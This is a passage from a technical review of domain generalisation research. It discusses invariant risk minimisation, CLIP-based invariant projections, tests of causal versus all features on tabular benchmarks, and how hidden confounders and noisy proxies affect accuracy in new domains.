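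The results were less favourable when the unstable feature carried some meaning of its own. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. With ordinary training, a misleading name lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. IRM with a strong penalty reduced this drop to 4.9 points, but overall test accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. With a weaker penalty, overall accuracy was 74.5% and the drop was 14.6 points. The 4.9-point figure may understate the harm from misleading names, because effects on positive and negative reviews partly cancelled out.

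These experiments show that IRM can work when the training domains expose the unstable feature and the new domain reverses it. Natural domains may not expose that feature. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dranker and colleagues in which IRM brought little benefit when the domains were natural genres of text, but did better when the researchers made the domains differ in a known bias.

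These results are evidence about predictive invariance. The main tests also keep the classes balanced in every domain, and Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that changing class proportions would be a problem for IRM when the label causes the text, as in the case of the two clinics.

### When pretraining has already covered the new domain

Leave-one-domain-out tests rely on the held-out domain being new to the network, which is doubtful if the network was pretrained on a large collection of other images. DomainBed starts from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Yu (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, found that such pretraining leaks information about the test domain, most clearly when that domain resembles ImageNet. DomainBed's results on PACS fit this finding. Ordinary training reached 97.2% accuracy with photographs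 held out and 79.3% with sketches held out, although photographs may just be easier to recognise.

Yu considers training from scratch the safest test but an impractical one, because many benchmark datasets are too small for it and real users start from pretrained networks. Good results after broad pretraining need not come from any invariance across the training domains. A network may work well at a new hospital because it was pretrained on similar images. The reason hardly matters to a user, but it does matter for testing the argument.

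Even very broad pretraining does not prepare a model for every domain. CLIP is a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to represent matching pairs by similar lists of numbers, called *embeddings*. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Invariant Causal Mechanism from Vision-Language Models*, tested CLIP on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at four locations. They trained a linear classifier on fixed CLIP embeddings from three locations and tested it on the fourth. Its accuracy averaged 60.2%, compared with 83.0% for a classifier trained on the test location itself.

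The embeddings therefore contained enough information for much better predictions, but the classifiers trained at other locations did not use it well. Unstable features may not explain the whole gap. A classifier trained at the test location also learns how common each species is there, and re-estimating those frequencies might close that part of the gap.

Further training can also weaken abilities a model gained in pretraining. When Song and colleagues trained CLIP's image encoder on some of the species, its accuracy on those species at new locations rose from 33.9% to 63.6%, but its accuracy on species left out of this training fell from 34.5% to 24.6%.

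### Predicting from CLIP's invariant factors

To reduce such losses, Song and colleagues developed CLIP-ICM, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They assume that latent factors produce each image, and that some of these factors are invariant across domains while others vary. They prove that, under their assumptions, a linear transformation of CLIP's embedding recovers the invariant factors. The method has three steps:

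1. Collect *interventional data*, using either images or text, that show how embeddings respond when the varying factors change.
2. Use these data to estimate a linear projection that keeps only the invariant factors.
3. Apply the projection to the embeddings of both images and class descriptions, and make predictions from the results.

A small example shows why a linear projection can be enough. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, c + s and c − s, where c describes the animal and s the lighting. Brightening the picture changes only s, so the first number rises by as much as the second falls, and their sum, 2c, stays the same. Comparing embeddings before and after the change therefore shows which combination to keep. But this comparison only reveals what the change affects. If every altered picture keeps its original background, the comparison provides no basis for removing the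 background.

Song and colleagues report significant gains over plain CLIP on datasets from DomainBed and on several variants of ImageNet, without retraining CLIP itself. They also give conditions under which predictions from the invariant factors have lower error in new domains. These conditions are necessary because discarding the varying factors can discard useful information, as in the earlier example of the stable symptom.

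CLIP-ICM starts from latent variables that produce the image, but its predictions test predictive invariance. It does not fit p(x|z) or estimate how the latent factors are distributed in a new domain. As with other learned representations, higher accuracy does not show that the projection has found the true latent factors.

### Causal variables inside a language model

Huang and colleagues, in work also presented at ICML in 2025, used variables inside a trained language model to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Researchers can observe and change such variables directly. On unfamiliar inputs, variables that play a causal role in producing the answer predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to their causal role.

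This supports the idea that causal features have a more stable relation to an outcome, which here is whether the model is correct. It is also an unusually direct test of predictive invariance, because researchers can intervene on the model to check which variables are causes. They cannot run the same check on a hidden state such as a patient's illness or a citizen's values. The result concerns the computation inside one network, so it does not show whether the process that produces X-rays or survey answers is the same in two domains.

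## Tests of causal features on tabular data

The columns of a table, unlike the pixels of an image, usually have known meanings, so researchers can select the causes of a label by hand instead of relying on an algorithm to find them. If causal relations are more stable than others, a model that uses only these columns should lose less accuracy in a new domain. Some medical researchers build models this way. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes one approach that keeps only the direct causes of an outcome and another that also keeps its direct effects.

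Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared causal features with all available features on 16 prediction tasks. They found no task on which the causal features generalised better.

### Sorting the features

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each asks for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether someone has diabetes, and has natural domains, such as regions, schools or types of health insurance. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift in tabular data. Nastl and Hardt sorted the features with the help of published research, government sources and a medical practitioner:

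- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the label, and it is hard to argue that the label affects them.
- *Arguably causal* features include all the causal ones. They also include features that affect the label but may be effects of it too, and features that plausibly affect it.
- *Anti-causal* features are almost certainly effects of the label and not causes.

The diabetes task has 25 features, of which four count as causal: sex, education, marital status and whether the person has smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Another 13 are arguably causal. Body mass index is one of these, because obesity raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also add weight. Six features, including high blood pressure, are anti-causal. The last two are the state and the year of the survey.

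For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 if the task had several training domains. These included boosted decision trees, neural networks and IRM. They tried 50 settings for each kind, training about 42,000 models in total. They chose the settings using validation data from the training domains, then compared the best combinations of old-domain and new-domain accuracy that each set of features achieved.

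### Accuracy in the old and new domains

In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domains, up to statistical error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and models with only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label for everyone.

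The differences varied greatly in size. The approximate ranges below cover all three sets of features and a rule that always predicts the more common label.

| Task | New domain | Causal / arguably causal / all features | Accuracy in the new domain | Drop from the old domain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Racial groups other than white | 4 / 17 / 25 | 82.5–83.5% | 4.2–5.0 |
| Income above $56,000 | Another US region | 4 / 15 / 23 | 60–80% | 2–8 |
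| Death in hospital | Patients with Medicare | 5 / 1,445 / 7,491 | 87–89% | 2–6 |

The choice of features matters a great deal for income but hardly at all for diabetes. The drop for diabetes is also weak evidence about whether the relations are stable. Even the constant rule loses 4.7 points, because diabetes is more common in the new domain.

This also makes it harder to compare drops in accuracy between domains. Models with all the features had a significantly smaller drop than those with causal features in seven tasks. Causal features had the smaller drop only for deaths in hospital, because the models predicted the more common label. The drops for all features and arguably causal features were indistinguishable in 15 tasks. So causal features did not reduce the drop, even though this measure can favour uninformative models. The conclusions were the same for balanced accuracy, which gives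 both labels equal weight.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, used the same sorting on some of the same tasks and give average accuracies in per cent:

| Model and features | Old domains | New domain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, causal | 81.2 | 69.9 | 11.3 |
| Boosted trees, arguably causal | 84.8 | 76.7 | 8.1 |
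| Boosted trees, all | 85.2 | 77.0 | 8.2 |
| Neural network, causal | 80.5 | 69.7 | 10.8 |
| Neural network, arguably causal | 81.9 | 73.8 | 8.1 |
| Neural network, all | 83.6 | 73.3 | 10.3 |

Most of the gain came from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the rest improved the boosted trees by 0.3 points in the new domain and worsened the neural network by 0.5. These averages come from five random settings, without tuning, so they don't contradict Nastl and Hardt's ranking. But they suggest that the strict causal set did badly largely because it was too small. The theory guarantees stability only for a model that has all the direct causes, and a diabetes model without body mass index lacks an important one.

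### Checks on the sorting

Nastl and Hardt trained about 460,000 more models for further tests. To see whether misclassifying a single feature mattered, they tried removing each causal feature and adding each remaining feature to the arguably causal set, one at a time. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks.

Only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, had subsets of features that did better in the new domain than the full set. The models did better in new schools without the feature that records which skill the question tests, such as rounding, even though the skill is clearly a cause of success. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this result, but the mix of skills differs a lot between the training and test schools, so the new schools may have practised skills that were rare in training.

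The 500 random subsets could easily miss a few good ones, because the income task alone has about 8 million possible subsets.

Another test used the five tasks with anti-causal features. On their own, these features predicted no better than the constant rule in the old domains, and in two tasks they predicted extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

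Algorithms did not find better features than the experts. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM and four other causally motivated methods never outperformed standard models trained on the arguably causal features. The result was similar on DomainBed's image collections. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks. Two other discovery algorithms selected high blood pressure as the cause of diabetes, though Nastl and Hardt consider it an effect.

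The results for IRM may reflect how the models were trained more than the value of invariance. After tuning, Reddy and colleagues' IRM models had exactly the same accuracy in all five runs on income (60.2% in the new domain), and the same was true for food stamps and for unemployment. The models probably predicted one label for everyone in each task.

The *Markov boundary* of a label consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* reports that in simulations where the true boundary was known, restricting a model to it often improved predictions substantially. Models restricted to boundaries estimated by discovery algorithms rarely outperformed models that used all the features. One reason is that these algorithms are designed to recover the causal structure. For that goal, leaving out a useful feature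 and keeping a useless one are both errors, but they harm predictions to very different degrees.

### Causal features with unstable relations

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues object in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) that the features labelled causal were often the unstable ones. They looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal features and all features, using Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each feature's relation to the label changed. The relation changed a lot for place of birth and race in the income task, and for age and difficulties with vision or memory in a task about public health insurance, although these features were labelled causal. It changed little or not at all for many non-causal features. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels are wrong or hidden variables affect the relations.

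A third possible explanation is that the measurements treat each feature separately. Suppose place of birth and education both affect income in the same way everywhere, but immigrants in one region are better educated. The relation between place of birth and income would then differ between regions, but a model with both features would be stable. The measurements therefore show that individual features were unstable, but not that the causal features were unstable as a group.

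To show that causal features can win, Machlanski and colleagues simulate a label from one causal feature x and several features r that they call non-causal:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where b·r is a weighted sum of the features r, and the noise has variance 1. In training s is 1. In the new domain s is either still 1 or has changed to −1, which reverses the relation between r and y.

If x and r are independent with mean zero and b·r has variance 1, the expected squared errors are easy to work out:

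| Features used | New domain with s = 1 | New domain with s = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| x only | 2 | 2 |
| x and r | 1 | 5 |

The example confirms that a model should drop features whose relation to the label reverses. This has little to do with causation, because if the sign of a had changed instead, dropping x would have been better. The condition closely resembles the one Salaudeen et al. give for benchmarks, and there is no sign that the non-causal features in these 16 tasks met it.

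The causal relations themselves may also differ between domains. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes seem to have improved learning in Tennessee but much less in California, and that social scientists rarely expect a causal effect to be the same everywhere. Food stamps are a likely case, since eligibility rules differ between states. Two equally poor families in different states can have different chances of receiving them, and choosing the right features of the families will not remove the difference.

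### Stable features that are not causes

Nastl and Hardt also removed the non-causal features one at a time to see which ones affected accuracy in the new domain. For predicting income, accuracy fell significantly without marital status or employer-provided health insurance. For voting, it fell without opinions on topics such as abortion and gun control. For sepsis, it fell without the identity of the hospital, perhaps because hospitals serve patients with different risks.

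This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, because it shows that particular non-causal features were still useful in the new domain, though their relation to the label may have changed somewhat. Discarding such a feature can make predictions worse, as the stable symptom in Kostin and colleagues' disease example showed, and even a somewhat unstable one may be worth keeping.

Simulations in which Nastl and Hardt shifted the label, the features or the hidden confounders by increasing amounts support the same conclusion. Using all the features was best except when only the anti-causal features shifted, and shifted strongly, in which case causal features did better.

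They also suggest a theoretical reason why using all features works: if every domain is a positive reweighting of every other, the best classifier in one domain is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features (covariate shift), but not in general. For example, the two clinics are positive reweightings of each other, since every combination of illness and test result occurs in both, but the best guess for a patient who tests positive is "ill" at clinic A and "healthy" at clinic B.

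### Hidden confounders that shift

A *hidden confounder* is an unobserved variable that affects both the features and the label. Reddy and colleagues attribute the success of ordinary training and of non-causal features to shifts in such variables. In one of their simulations, y rises with x within every domain but falls with x in the pooled data, because domains with larger values of x also have a confounder that lowers y. Regression on x alone and IRM both learn the wrong direction. Adding each domain's average x and similar summaries as inputs restores the right one. In a new domain, these summaries must be computed from unlabelled data, so the method is a form of domain adaptation.

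Their main theorem uses *mutual information*, I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Φ be the model's features, ŷ its prediction and e the domain. The information that predictions carry about the label is always

I(y; ŷ) = I(Φ; y | e) − I(Φ; y | ŷ) + D.

The first term is what the features reveal about the label within a domain. The second is the part of the features' information that the prediction fails to use. The last term, D, can be written in two equivalent ways:

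D = I(y; e) − I(y; e | Φ) = I(Φ; e) − I(Φ; e | y).

The theorem states that D is zero if a hidden confounder affects both features and label, and either the features cause the label or the label causes the features. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a good model has to learn relations specific to each domain, rather than only invariant ones.

The proof does not work. For features that cause the label, it derives from the causal graph that the first expression for D cannot be negative and the second cannot be positive. The two expressions are always equal, so D would have to be exactly zero in every such case, but it can be positive. Suppose the features record the confounder almost perfectly. Given the features, the domain then adds almost no information about the label, so I(y; e | Φ) is close to zero. The label's overall frequency can still differ between domains, which makes I(y; e) and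 therefore D positive.

The broader idea survives without the theorem. The admission example already showed that a shift in a hidden variable can change the best prediction rule for each domain. It is less clear that such shifts explain the results on real tables, and three pieces of evidence that Reddy and colleagues offer are weak:

- They estimate how much the relation between features and label changes, I(y; e | x), in eight tasks. In seven of them the estimate is between 1.9 and 2.1, but the true value cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no label. The estimates must be badly off.
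- The first two terms of the formula, taken together, rise with accuracy across five training methods. This is hardly surprising, because they differ from the information in the predictions only by D.
- They asked GPT-4o, a language model, to list possible hidden confounders. It suggested plausible ones, such as state policies on public assistance, but a list of candidates is not a measurement of their effect.

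Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, offer an alternative to learning a separate relation for each domain. They define a stronger form of invariance that allows generalisation despite hidden confounding, even when the data do not determine the causal function. On both simulated and real data, they report better results than with ordinary training.

In a follow-up paper, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue that boosted trees do so well on tables because boosting, which adds many small models one after another, implicitly divides the data into groups within which the relation to the label is stable. If so, ordinary training with boosted trees already does some of what special methods attempt, without needing to know the domains.

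### A hidden cause and a noisy proxy

Features caused by an unobserved state z are measurements of z, whether or not they cause the label. Blood pressure and cholesterol, for instance, may both reflect a person's metabolic health. Dropping them because they do not cause diabetes discards information about z.

For example, let y be next year's blood sugar, x sugar consumption, z poor metabolic health and w a blood pressure reading, all on standardised scales:

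y = x + z + ε_y,  w = z + ε_w.

The noise terms and z each have variance 1, and x, z and the noise are independent. Blood pressure has no effect on blood sugar here. The mean of z is 0 in the old domain and 2 in the new one, and everything else stays the same.

A model that uses only the observed cause predicts x. Its squared error in the old domain is 2, one unit from z and one from ε_y. In the new domain, its predictions are also too low by 2 on average, which adds 4. A model with both features predicts x + 0.5w. The reading w rises along with z, so it corrects half of the shift automatically:

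| Prediction | Squared error in the old domain | In the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| x + 0.5w | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| x + 0.5w + 1, with the average of z re-estimated | – | 1.5 |

The third rule estimates the average of z without labels, using the average blood pressure in the new domain, which is 2. This is the same kind of correction as re-estimating a clinic's prevalence, and here it removes the loss completely.

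The proxy helps even though its relation to the label is not invariant. The best rule with x and w has an intercept of 0 in the old domain and 1 in the new one. As with the ten admission tests, a search for features with an invariant relation to y would find none, but a model with all the features would be more accurate in both domains and lose less accuracy between them, as in many of Nastl and Hardt's tasks.

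This advantage can disappear if the measurement changes, however. Suppose z still averages 0 in the new domain, but a different monitor adds δ to every reading. The rule with both features then has an error of 1.5 + 0.25δ², while the rule with x alone still has an error of 2. Once δ exceeds about 1.4, using only the cause is better.

Neither Nastl and Hardt nor Reddy and colleagues test this interpretation of the results on real tables with real data. They fit no measurement model and do not re-estimate a latent distribution. The extra features may instead have had a stable relation to the label, with no shift in a hidden state. A direct test would fit a shared measurement model to the same tasks, re-estimate the latent distribution in each new domain, and compare the result with boosted trees that use all the features.

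Simulations by Reddy and colleagues support the mechanism. They generated up to 20 proxies of a hidden confounder with a mean of −2 or 2 in training and 0 or 4 in the test domains. The error fell as they added proxies, and when they made a single proxy less noisy. But they made the proxies depend on the confounder in the same way in every domain, so the results cannot show that real tables have a shared measurement model.

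*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a test on real data. Its method trains a separate predictor for each value of the hidden confounder and combines them, with the help of a proxy. The method outperformed others on several benchmarks. It requires every value of the confounder in the new domain to have occurred in training, which is the same support condition as before. Its accuracy does not show that the inferred values are the true ones.

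Nastl and Hardt mention one real case in which the measurement changed. An earlier study trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital replaced its information system in 2008, models that used the raw entries became much less accurate. Models that used entries grouped by physical quantity, with different codes for heart rate combined, for example, lost surprisingly little accuracy. Nastl and Hardt see this as possible support for causal modelling. The result also fits the idea that the patients' underlying states kept their relation to the outcome while the way of recording them changed. In this case, experts supplied the new measurement model by hand.
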